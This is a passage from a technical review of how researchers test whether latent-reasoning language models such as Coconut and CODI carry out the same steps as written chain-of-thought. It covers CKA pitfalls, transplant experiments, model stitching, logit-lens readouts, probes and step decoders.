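
for $n$ items. If both sets of 64 states effectively spread over 30 directions, unrelated pairs would score 0.48 on average. With 50 directions they would score 0.79. Nobody can tell how much of the reported similarity is due to the small sample without knowing $D$ or shuffling the pairs.

Shuffling is cheap. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026), which compares the states of a sender and a receiver of messages, does it 1,000 times and computes

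$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{1000 + 1}$$

Even with a tiny $p$, the similarity could come from both systems storing how far along the solution was. If the 64 steps included first, second and later steps, two systems that stored only this would get a CKA of 1.

A different problem is that the trained map can raise cosine similarity even when the latent thoughts contain no information about the subtotal. In an invented example, suppose every written-step state is $(10, m)$, where $m$ is 1 or −1 and records whether the subtotal is even or odd, and every latent thought is $(0, 10)$. Without a map, the cosine similarity averages zero. A map that sends $(0, 10)$ to $(10, 0)$ raises it to 0.995, because all the written-step states point in nearly the same direction. The map can therefore score much better than no map just by moving latent thoughts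 to the region where written-step states lie. In Chang and colleagues' plot, the two kinds of state are in separate regions before mapping. A better baseline would be to guess the average written-step state every time.

The map may also have memorised its training pairs. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama, whose states have 4,096 entries, the map has about 16.8 million parameters. At three or four steps per problem, 1,000 problems give 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. When there are fewer pairs than entries, a linear map can usually fit them all exactly, even if they are matched at random. The team doesn't mention testing the map on problems it wasn't trained on.

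The same doubt applies to another of their results. They trained a small network to give falling scores to successive states between the question and the answer, and the score fell at every step in 99.0% of cases. They take this as evidence of a directed descent towards the solution, but the network could have succeeded by recognising each state's position in the sequence.

The vocabulary test does include a comparison with random guessing, but that is very easy to beat when the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. Arithmetic steps reuse a few symbols and many numbers from the question, so always guessing the most common of these would be a fairer comparison.

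### What happened when the team changed the latent thoughts

Chang and colleagues also altered the latent thoughts and recorded how often the final answer changed:

| Change | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all latent thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early one towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
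| Move an early one by one gradient step towards the answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use another problem's latent thoughts | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use another problem's written steps | 95.0% | −4.51 |

With all latent thoughts removed, about 89% of answers stayed the same, and the target answer typically became only about 14% less probable. Keeping the first latent thought lowered the share of changed answers by only two percentage points. The researchers still concluded from these removals that early latent thoughts are critical.

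The transplant results fit the paper's conclusion even less well. If a latent thought encoded "180 employees got promoted" and the model relied on it, then swapping in latent thoughts from an unrelated problem should make the answer wrong. Swapping in another problem's written steps cut the target answer's probability to about 1% of its original value, while using another problem's latent thoughts changed only one answer in 40, fewer than removing the latent thoughts did. The model apparently benefits a little from having something in those positions, but it hardly matters which problem the vectors came from. The latent thoughts seem more like the filler tokens discussed earlier than a compressed solution.

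Chang and colleagues also report a figure they call directional, which measures how often a transplant shifts the model towards the answer to the problem the transplanted material came from. It was 48.3% for latent thoughts and 30.0% for written steps. They draw the opposite conclusion from this figure, that latent thoughts transfer "reasoning plans" better than text does.

The paper doesn't define this figure precisely, and neither obvious reading supports that conclusion. The figure may count the cases in which the other problem's answer became even slightly more probable. A small random disturbance would then produce about 50%, so 48.3% is no evidence of a transferred plan. Or the figure may be the share of changed answers that became the other problem's answer. In that case, latent thoughts transferred the answer in 1.2% of problems (48.3% of 2.5%), and written steps did so in 28.5% (30.0%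 of 95.0%).

The two targeted edits show that latent thoughts can influence the answer, so the transplants failed for some reason other than the model ignoring those positions altogether. But the team designed these edits to make the right answer more probable, which they could do without correcting any intermediate value.

Chang and colleagues also used their findings to improve accuracy. One method moves the average of the last two latent thoughts towards the trained map's output for that average. On the GSM8K test, this and four other methods raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and accuracy rose in every combination of method, model and dataset they tried. This consistency is some evidence that the directions they found are useful. However, for Coconut on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the accuracies from tuning on a validation set are identical to the reported test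 accuracies, so the validation and test sets may not have been separate. They also don't report what happens when the vectors are moved equally far in a random direction.

The results are compatible with a model whose latent thoughts contain traces of the written steps but which seldom needs those traces. They don't support the claim that the hidden process gets its answers through the written steps.

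### Which latent thought goes with which step

Better statistics would not solve the problem of matching steps. The employee problem has four equations and six latent thoughts, and it is unclear which latent thoughts correspond to the second equation, 600 × 10 / 100 = 60.

Coconut's training replaces the second equation with latent thoughts 3 and 4. Ferreira and colleagues describe SIM-CoT as matching the $k$-th latent thought to the $k$-th written step, which would pair that equation with latent thought 2. *CoLT* (2026), a method for models that also handle images, gives each latent thought an equal share of the written tokens. If the equations are equally long, the second one corresponds to the latter half of latent thought 2 and all of latent thought 3. Each of these training rules may be right for the model trained with it, but none is a safe guide to another model. CODI's training doesn't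 assign latent thoughts to steps, and even Coconut's schedule doesn't force a latent thought to hold the equation it replaced.

Averaging reduces the damage from a wrong match, but it can mix vectors that do different jobs. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, a blog post about CODI, found that the final answer was easiest to detect at latent thoughts 2 and 4, and reports signs that CODI alternates between computing a value and storing it. If so, the average of two neighbouring thoughts would not cleanly represent either operation.

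Averaging also raises cosine similarity. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) attributes this to a concentration effect, in which the random part of an average of $n$ vectors shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose every latent thought and every written-step state is the sum of a shared vector and its own unrelated vector of equal length. One latent thought has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with a written-step state, the average of two has 0.58, and the average of six has 0.65. Problems with short solutions have more latent thoughts per step, so they would look more faithful because of averaging alone.

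### Which layer and token to compare

Chang and colleagues compared final-layer states for both latent thoughts and written steps. This makes sense for latent thoughts, because the model feeds that state back. But in written reasoning, the final layer prepares the next token. In the equation format that Coconut and CODI use, the same marker follows almost every equation except the last, so the state at the end of an equation may mostly encode that marker. The subtotal could be much clearer at an earlier layer, or at the token where the model is about to write the result.

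The choice of layer can greatly change the score. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) measured linear CKA between layers of one model reading the same solutions to 8,192 problems. Layers 24 and 32 scored 0.842, while layers 16 and 17 scored 0.038. The low score is not evidence that the model switched to different reasoning between two neighbouring layers. A hidden reasoner that did the same work as a written one, but one layer later, could score just as low.

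That study also had to compare solutions of different lengths, so it divided each solution into eight equal stretches, averaged the states within each stretch, and joined the eight averages into one vector. However, a stretch can contain parts of two steps, and the resulting score doesn't show which step matched.

### When similarity is the training target

CODI's training rewards a match with written reasoning only at the colon before the answer. This still affects the latent thoughts, because they can help produce the matching state at that colon.

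*KaVa* (2025) trains the hidden process to match a compressed version of the written reasoning's cache, the stored vectors through which attention reads earlier positions. It presents the layer-by-layer cosine similarity between the two caches for an example problem. This is a useful check on where the training worked, but a match isn't independent evidence that hidden reasoning naturally follows the written steps.

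Training for similarity can make the similarity score a bad guide to performance. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studied models that generate latent vectors between processing an image and answering a question about it. Training pushes these vectors towards visual targets. Across five versions of the method, accuracy fell as the vectors matched their targets more closely (correlation −0.94). The models largely bypassed the vectors when answering. Five versions are a small sample, and visual targets are not arithmetic steps, but the result shows that a model can learn to produce vectors that match their targets without using those vectors to answer.

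*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that hidden reasoners often reach high accuracy without relying on their latent reasoning, and that this is less common when training supervises the latent steps more closely. So researchers shouldn't dismiss every match that comes from training, but they need a separate test of whether the model uses what it has learned to imitate.

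### One other CKA comparison

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) makes the other CKA comparison closest to this question, and there appears to be no similar study using RSA. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, such as whether the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. One model learned to write its reasoning. For another, they gradually stopped scoring the written steps during training so that the model, which has no latent thoughts, would internalise them.

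On one set of questions, the internalised reasoner had a CKA of 0.9890 with the written reasoner and 0.4757 with a model trained only on answers. The second figure is more informative because very high CKA scores are common. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* reports a CKA of 0.9997 between English and French versions of sentences in one language model. By including the answer-only model, Wang and colleagues can at least show that training on written steps made a difference.

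The comparison, however, used states from the last token of the prompt, before the written reasoner had produced any steps. The result shows that the two models, both trained on the same written explanations, represent the questions in similar ways, but it can't show that they then go through the same steps.

### A better design

A more informative study would use questions from fixed templates, so that every problem has the same number of steps in the same order. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* uses tasks of this kind, in which each value in a chain of polynomial operations depends on the one before. With such tasks, researchers can compute CKA separately for each step across many problems, so a step's position in the solution can't produce the match.

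Instead of deciding in advance which latent thoughts go with which step, they can compare all of them with all the steps. These invented scores for two hidden reasoners, P and Q, show what to look for:

| Latent thoughts | P: step 1 | P: step 2 | P: step 3 | Q: step 1 | Q: step 2 | Q: step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
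| 5 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Q's scores are lower than P's but are better evidence of matching steps, because each pair of latent thoughts in P resembles every step about equally. That would happen if all the states mainly encoded the question. If a reasoner worked out 180 and 60 together, its first row would have two high scores, which a fixed matching rule could miss.

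Such a table needs one version for every combination of layer and token, and some of these will look good by chance. Researchers should choose the combination on one set of problems and report the scores on another. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* used two separate sets of 4,096 problems for its layer comparison. Any trained map needs the same separation, and it should be compared with a map trained on shuffled pairs to show how much of the score comes from fitting alone.

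Coconut and CODI should have separate results, each compared with a control model trained without the feature that supposedly produces the hidden reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) used controls that lacked either the feedback of hidden states or the staged training. These controls still showed patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of reasoning, including arithmetic decodable from the latent thoughts. A CKA table like Q's would be weak evidence of hidden reasoning if a control produced it too.

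The last part would be a more precise version of Chang and colleagues' transplant. In a copy of the employee problem where 20% of employees got promoted instead of 30%, the first subtotal falls from 180 to 120 and the answer rises from 360 to 420. Researchers would move the latent thoughts that best match the first step from the copy into the original, then let the model compute the later latent thoughts again. If the moved thoughts carry the subtotal and the model uses it, the answer should change to 420.

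## Model stitching: whether one reasoner can continue from the other's states

Model stitching moves states between two different networks, whereas the transplant at the end of the previous section moves latent thoughts between two runs of the same hidden reasoner. Researchers use a small trained map to join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. If the combined network still performs well, the receiver can use what the sender computed. In the employee problem, stitching could test whether a written reasoner can continue from a latent thought and write the remaining equations correctly, or whether a hidden reasoner can continue from a written step.

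### Joining two frozen networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method with image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet with those of another network trained on the same photographs. When the two parts were connected directly, the combined network got more than 99% of images wrong. They then trained a linear map between the parts and left everything else frozen. AlexNet's own error rate was 43%. With the map, the combined network's error rate was also 43% when the parts were joined after the first layer, 46% after the second, third or fourth, and 50% after the fifth. When the early layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error rate was 43% after the first layer and 65% after the fifth.

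Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a score, the stitching penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{T}\, \mathcal{L}\big(R_{>\ell} \circ T \circ S_{\le k}\big) - \mathcal{L}(R)$$

Here $S_{\le k}$ is the sender's layers up to layer $k$, $R_{>\ell}$ is the receiver's layers after layer $\ell$, and $T$ is the map. $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate on the task, so a penalty of 3% means the replacement lowers accuracy by three percentage points. The penalty can also be negative, as it was when Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of one trained on 25,000, which improved its accuracy.

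The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. Most researchers use a linear map plus a constant, and in a transformer they apply the same map at every token. Between two versions of GPT-2 Small, such a map still has about 590,000 trainable parameters.

### Why stitching and CKA can disagree

CKA and RSA measure how a set of states is arranged, while stitching tests whether another network can use those states. In the earlier four-problem example, the written reasoner stores $(3s, m)$, where $m$ records whether the subtotal is even or odd. Hidden reasoner A stores $(3s, 0)$ and B stores $(s, 3m)$. Suppose the written reasoner's later layers get the answer from the sign of the second entry.

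For B, a map that triples the first entry and divides the second by 3 reproduces the written states exactly, so the penalty is zero. For A, no map can help, because problems 1 and 2 have identical states but different answers, as do problems 3 and 4. The stitched network gets half of them right, a penalty of 50 percentage points. CKA ranked the two in the opposite order, with 0.99 for A and 0.22 for B.

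CKA and stitching also give different results on real networks. Bansal and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on labels with one that had learned most of its layers without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. Conversely, rotating all of a network's states leaves CKA at 1, but the next layer usually can't use the rotated states.

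The two measures are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched model's error using kernel alignment, the quantity on which CKA is based. But as A shows, a high CKA doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use the states.

Unlike CKA, stitching can also give different results depending on which model's states are passed to the other. If the hidden reasoner's states contain every written subtotal along with much else, the written reasoner may continue from them well. The reverse may fail because the written reasoner's states lack something the hidden reasoner uses.

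### Two ways to train the map

Task-loss matching trains the map on the combined network's answers:

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{loss}\big(R_{>\ell}(T(S_{\le k}(x))),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The target $y$ is either the correct answer to $x$ or the answer the receiver would normally give. Direct matching ignores answers and trains the map to reproduce the receiver's own states on the same inputs:

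$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,T(S_{\le k}(x)) - R_{\le \ell}(x)\,\big\|^2$$

Fitting the map is ordinary linear regression, so researchers can solve for it exactly, without gradual training. They can score the map by the remaining distance or by running the receiver and checking its accuracy.

In the example, direct matching turns B's state for problem 1, (1, 3), into the written state (3, 1). Because the receiver only needs a positive second entry, task-loss matching could just as well turn it into (0, 100), a state the written reasoner never produces itself.

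Direct matching has the opposite weakness, because it aims to reproduce everything in the receiver's states, whether or not the receiver uses it. For A, it misses $m$ but perfectly reproduces $3s$, which accounts for 90% of the variation in the written states. The fit is good when measured by distance, but the stitched network still gets only half the problems right. A direct map should therefore be tested on how the stitched network behaves, as well as on how close the mapped states are to the receiver's own.

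Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different starting weights. On a 20-layer network, task-loss matching recovered almost all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers and at least 80% of it at every layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others. They got the most reliable results by starting from the direct solution and then training on the task.

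### Layers that don't match themselves

Task-loss matching can succeed even between layers that should not match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every layer of 16 small image classifiers to every layer of the others. They found that a sender's layer worked well with almost any earlier layer of the receiver, even a distant one, though they had expected each layer to work best with its counterpart at the same depth.

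One explanation is that the later layers still contained everything the earlier ones did. Another is that the map produced unusual states that happened to make the receiver give the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues suspected the second and checked how far the mapped states were from the receiver's normal ones. The differences were mostly in the direction they predicted, but too small and inconsistent to show which explanation was right.

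*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) gives stronger evidence for it. Balogh and Jelasity stitched ten copies of ResNet-18 and ten small vision transformers, both within each network and between networks of the same design. Any reasonable measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself within its own network, and usually as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design.

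| Measure | Same layer found within a ResNet | Within a transformer | Between ResNets | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

In about three quarters of the transformer cases, task-loss matching rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training caused this, because each map started from the direct solution, which passes the test perfectly.

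Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal states from foreign ones. The detectors easily identified most of the states produced by task-loss matching, and often separated them completely from the normal ones. This happened even in some cases where a layer was stitched to itself, and leaving the state unchanged would have been a perfect solution. Direct matching produced normal-looking states whenever its stitched networks performed well.

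A map trained on the task could therefore make a written reasoner produce the right answer from a hidden reasoner's state, even if that state doesn't resemble any written step.

### Networks that rely on different cues

A stitched network can also perform well when its two halves have learned to use different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one classifier to recognise handwritten digits by shape and another to recognise background colours. On images where each digit had its own colour, the shape network's late layers performed at least as well with the colour network's early layers as with their original ones.

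The colour network might have preserved information about shape, so the team removed the digits. They used plain coloured images to train and test a map into a network that had only seen grey digits. That network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network classified every coloured image correctly. The map only had to send red to where the receiver normally represented one digit, green to where it represented another, and so on.

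The sender doesn't have to be a network. Smith and colleagues made a cluster of random vectors for each class and stitched the clusters into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5% for joins before the first two blocks, 96.6% at the third block, and 100% at every later join, compared with 76.1% for the receiver on real photographs. They also stitched an ImageNet network into one trained on birdsong and reached 88.4% on ten classes of photographs, above the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own recordings.

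The team argues that stitching works when the sender's states form well-separated groups, whatever the groups mean. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random clusters. Stitching should be especially likely to mislead on reasoning tasks with few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a sender that has guessed the answer from the wording needs only two clusters, and the map can send each cluster to a state that makes the receiver give the matching answer.

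Maps can also pick up cues that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, joined two image classifiers trained on different tasks, using images with added pixels that gave away the class. The stitched network used these pixels, although neither original network had been trained on them. This happened with both direct matching and task-loss matching, so direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem.

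### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose training the map on images made from random noise. They adjust each image until the sender's state at the join is almost the same as for a real photograph. They then train the map to make the receiver respond as it normally would to the adjusted image, and test the result on real photographs.

Suppose the sender uses colour and the receiver uses shape. An image with the right colours but no recognisable shape produces the same response in the sender as the photograph does, but a different response in the receiver. The map then learns the wrong response for the photograph, which the test detects. If both networks use the same information, the receiver also responds to the two images in the same way, and the map still works.

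The team tested this by stitching a network that had learned to rely on coloured pixels into one that had learned from ordinary images. With standard stitching, the two scored as highly similar in the later layers, whichever way the team trained the map. With the new training images, similarity quickly fell to chance. The method also greatly reduced the use of cues that neither network had learned. It doesn't work when the map is trained only on correct labels, because that training doesn't use the receiver's response to the noise image.

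It isn't clear which version is best. In transformers, matching the receiver's outputs generally gave the highest similarity but also let through more of the unwanted cues. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the method is harder to apply to text because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can. Researchers could instead look for pairs of questions that have different subtotals but give the hidden reasoner nearly the same state. A would fail this test immediately because its states for problems 1 and 2 are identical.

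Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, takes a different approach and replaces only part of the receiver's state. Each network gets its own scaled rotation $Q$, chosen so that the information relevant to the answer ends up in the same few coordinates in both networks. The new state is

$$h' = Q_R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_R h_R + D\,Q_S h_S\big)$$

where $h_R$ and $h_S$ are the receiver's and sender's states, $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ selects the coordinates to swap. Take the written reasoner's state for problem 2, (3, −1), and B's state for problem 3, (−1, 3). Dividing B's state by 3 makes its second entry 1. Swapping in only that entry gives (3, 1), a state the written reasoner normally has for problem 1. Its topic comes from the receiver and its subtotal from the sender.

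Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction. On a counting task, this method needed at least four coordinates to work well, while ordinary stitching was almost perfect with only two. Grant's explanation is that ordinary maps can use parts of the sender's state that the sender itself does not use, and that they need to produce only one working state for each answer.

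Two-way swaps are a stricter test, but Grant acknowledges that they may still move some irrelevant information. Researchers must also specify what the receiver should do after each swap. This is straightforward for arithmetic, because they can calculate the answer that a changed subtotal should give.

### Stitching a hidden reasoner to a written one

No published experiment appears to have stitched a hidden reasoner to a written one to test whether they compute the same thing. Chang and colleagues trained a linear map from latent thoughts to written-step states, which is a form of direct matching, but they didn't have a written reasoner continue from the mapped states.

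*LaTER* (2026) comes close to stitching. It lets an existing language model take several latent steps and then switch to written reasoning, which uses fewer tokens than usual. But the model keeps its full cache when it switches, including everything it stored about the question, so the method can save tokens even if the latent steps don't contain any particular written step.

A direct test could use Coconut and a written reasoner trained from the same copy of GPT-2. Their states have the same length and probably similar coordinates, so researchers should first try transplanting a state without a map. If the unchanged state works, the success can't be due to the map. Trying this first is even more important for CODI, which uses one network for both modes.

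To stitch from hidden to written reasoning, researchers would run Coconut on the employee problem and record the latent thoughts that best match the first equation, 600 × 30 / 100 = 180. They would give the written reasoner the question, followed by a meaningless placeholder instead of that equation. At a chosen layer, they would replace the placeholder's hidden state with the mapped latent thought and let the model write the rest of the solution. Leaving the equation in the text would spoil the test because the model could read 180 there.

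To test the reverse direction, researchers would record the written reasoner's state at the end of the first equation, map it, and feed it to Coconut in place of a latent thought. Coconut is trained with two latent thoughts per equation, so they would have to replace both, because the old value might survive in one left unchanged. With CODI, they would also have to choose whether to insert the state before or after the small network that transforms each latent thought.

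The two directions could give different results. In the recruitment problem, a hidden reasoner that takes the two-step route computes 8 and then 24, but never 16. Its state for 8 might work in both directions, but it couldn't supply a 16 to the written reasoner and wouldn't need one. Testing each step separately could therefore show where the two routes differ, which a single score for the whole solution would miss.

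Each direction needs a lower and an upper baseline. For the lower one, the receiver gets the placeholder with no useful state. For the upper one, it gets its own state, recorded during a normal run and moved in the same way. A written step normally spreads information over several tokens and layers, so a single state may not be enough even when it comes from the same model. If $a$ stands for accuracy, the useful quantity is

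$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{stitched}} - a_{\text{placeholder}}}{a_{\text{own state}} - a_{\text{placeholder}}}$$

Raw accuracy can be high even when the transfer fails. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that CODI on GPT-2 got 41.8% of arithmetic questions right with its latent thoughts and 25.6% without them. With these as the upper and lower baselines, a stitched CODI that scored 28% would have two thirds of the normal accuracy but would recover only about 15% of what the latent thoughts contribute. On ProsQA, CODI scored 80.0% with or without its latent thoughts, so even a map that transferred nothing useful would appear to preserve full accuracy.

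### The receiver can recompute the missing value

The late layers of an image classifier receive all their input through the join, but later positions in a language model can still attend to the question. The written reasoner can therefore recalculate the number of promoted employees as 600 × 30 / 100, and it would write 180 + 60 = 240 even if the transplanted state contained no information.

Grant found a case where this matters. The recurrent networks in the counting study carried a running count in their hidden states, while the transformers recomputed the count from earlier tokens at each step. Swaps between the two kinds of network had low accuracy, although CKA and RSA suggested their hidden states were fairly similar. Coconut and CODI are also transformers. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, restoring the original states at the question's positions brought back the original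 answers to ProsQA questions, while restoring the latent thoughts had almost no effect.

One precaution is to remove the number from the receiver's question, for example by writing "some of the employees" instead of "30%". Blocking attention to "30%" after the model has read the question isn't enough, because the states of later words may already contain the number. But a question with a missing number is unlike anything in the training data, so the receiver might fail for that reason alone.

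Giving the two reasoners different numbers avoids this problem. Suppose the sender reads the original question, with 600 employees, 30% promoted and 10% receiving a bonus. The receiver reads about 500 employees, 20% promoted and 15% receiving a bonus. Its answer then shows what the transplanted state supplied:

| What the receiver takes from the transplanted state | Its calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
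| Nothing; it recomputes everything | 500 − (100 + 75) | 325 |
| The first subtotal, 180 | 500 − (180 + 75) | 245 |
| The promoted share, 30% | 500 − (150 + 75) | 275 |
| The later total, 240 | 500 − 240 | 260 |
| The finished answer | 360 | 360 |

Only an answer of 245 shows that the receiver used the first subtotal as a subtotal. Changing all three numbers matters because if both questions had 600 employees, a state containing only "30%" would lead to the same answer as one containing 180. If only the promoted share differed, a receiver that copied the sender's final answer would also look right.

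Researchers also need mismatched questions when they train the map on the task. If the questions match, the receiver can get the right answer by itself, so training does little to make the map pass on the subtotal. A failed stitch would then show only that training had not required the map to pass it on.

### Held-out values and other senders

The map could still succeed on mismatched questions by acting as a lookup table. Suppose a sender stores each subtotal as an unrelated random vector with 768 entries. For up to 768 different subtotals, one linear map can almost always send each vector to exactly the state the written reasoner uses for that number. This is the arithmetic version of Smith and colleagues' random clusters. The map would fail on any subtotal not used to fit it, because the other random vectors carry no information about where the new one should go.

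The test set should therefore contain subtotals that never occur in the map's training set, not just new questions with familiar subtotals. But a model might store 180 digit by digit, in which case the training set has to include every digit in every position before the map can be expected to handle new combinations. Failure on numbers far outside the training range would be weak evidence that the two reasoners store subtotals differently.

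A linear map can also carry out some of the reasoning. If a sender stores the number promoted along direction $u$ and the number with a bonus along direction $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles, then a map to the receiver's direction $w$ can add them:

$$w(u+v)^{\top}(180u + 60v) = 240w$$

The receiver would get 240 even if the sender had never done the third step. To prevent this, researchers could train the map on the first step and use it unchanged on the third. The map would then be trained only to carry a single subtotal, which doesn't require learning addition.

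Reusing the map also detects hidden reasoner C from the earlier section, which updates the wrong entry of its state. With a new map for each step, C stitches perfectly to the written reasoner. If researchers reuse the map from before the step, the written reasoner gets every answer wrong. Such a failure is less conclusive in real models, which might store the first and third subtotals in different places.

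Researchers also need to know how well the same procedure works when the sender hasn't learned to reason in latent thoughts. Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as a control and found high penalties, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* also suggests using a random network to measure how much the map learns by itself. But a random network is too weak a control, because its states don't form the neat clusters that made Smith and colleagues' noise so effective.

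As with CKA, the original GPT-2 is a better control. Another is a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, which might reach the answer without going through the steps. Each control needs its own map, trained in the same way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also provides a model trained in Coconut's stages that uses fixed, learned tokens in place of latent thoughts. If this model's states lead the written reasoner to 245 as often as Coconut's do, feeding hidden states back doesn't explain why the subtotal is available.

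Failed stitches remain hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity treat failure under task-loss matching as good evidence that two networks differ, because the method is so permissive. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that training can get stuck, so a stitched network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best map could achieve. A failure is more convincing if the receiver can continue from its own transplanted state and if maps trained from several different starting values all fail. Even then, the hidden reasoner might encode 180 in a form that no linear map can translate.

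## Whether written steps can be read out of hidden ones

Stitching tests whether another network can continue from a hidden state. A more direct approach is to look for the written step in the hidden states, for instance by checking whether any latent thought in the employee problem contains 180. Researchers do this with the logit lens (which reuses the model's own output layer), linear probes, or trained decoders that write out a whole step as text. A tool that learns more can recover more steps, but makes it harder to tell whether a step came from the model or from the tool.

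### The logit lens

The logit lens passes a hidden state through the output layer $W$ to see which tokens it favours. For the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, it computes

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

At the last layer, the lens does the same calculation the model does when it writes a token. Latent thoughts are last-layer states, so the lens shows what the model would have written at that point if it had been in text mode. The result may not mean anything, because Coconut's training doesn't score the latent positions.

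In practice, written steps can often be read out of hidden ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the example of a problem where Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut's first hidden state has 3 and 10 among its top three tokens, and 30 ranks first in the next. Two states later, 5 and 8 are in the top three, and 40 ranks first in the state after that. In the last state, the top token is 70, the answer.

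The lens only finds single tokens. A decimal such as 0.5 takes several, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to count a 5 as a match for it. The lens also misses anything stored in directions that don't correspond to words. Its results depend on how far down the ranked list of tokens researchers look. For three of the four models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study, the top ten tokens held at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem, but CODI on Llama needed about 5,000 tokens to reach that share.

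### Linear probes

A linear probe learns which direction to read. Researchers record hidden states for many problems with known subtotals $m$, fit a vector $a$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat m = a^{\top}h + b$$

comes as close to $m$ as possible, and then test the probe on new problems. This can find a subtotal that the output layer would miss. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used probes alongside the lens to study CODI on chains of operations, and found that the model does the last operation only when it writes the answer.

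The probe may do the arithmetic itself, as a stitching map can. If a state in the recruitment problem stores the 3 founders and the 5 early recruits separately, a probe can add them and output 8, even if the model never adds them. A linear probe can't multiply two stored numbers, so finding 180 in the employee problem would be better evidence that the model did the arithmetic than finding 8. But hidden states contain many nonlinear mixtures of the input, which can help the probe approximate a product. Researchers therefore need to fit the same probe to a model that hasn't learned the task and count only the improvement over that baseline.

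### Decoders that write out the step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, trained a second language model to turn each latent thought into text. This decoder has the same design as the reasoner. It receives one latent thought $z_k$, without the question, and learns to write the $k$-th step of the reference solution one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log p_{\phi}\big(y_{k,t}\mid z_k,\; y_{k,<t}\big)$$

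Here $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of step $k$, and $\phi$ stands for the decoder's parameters. The loss also changes the reasoner, because the training signal passes back through the decoder into $z_k$. The finished model can answer questions without the decoder, but researchers can keep the decoder to display the steps.

Wei and colleagues designed the decoder to prevent a form of collapse. When they trained Coconut with more latent thoughts than usual, one run fell to 12.5% accuracy. Its latent thoughts had become nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.21 between them, compared with 28.34 in a successful run of the same length. Under the logit lens, they contained mostly numbers and had lost operators such as + and −. Adding the decoder raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the written reasoner's 42.7%.

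In one of their examples, a farm has 120 melons, and Ashlyn harvests 30% of them and later three quarters of the rest. The decoder turns the latent thoughts into 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, 3/4 × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. The decoder could have calculated some of these results itself instead of reading them from the latent thoughts. It isn't given the question, so it must have got 0.3 and 120 from the latent thought. But when it writes 36, it already has "0.3 × 120 =" in its context, and it has trained on equations from hundreds of thousands of problems, so it can probably do the multiplication.

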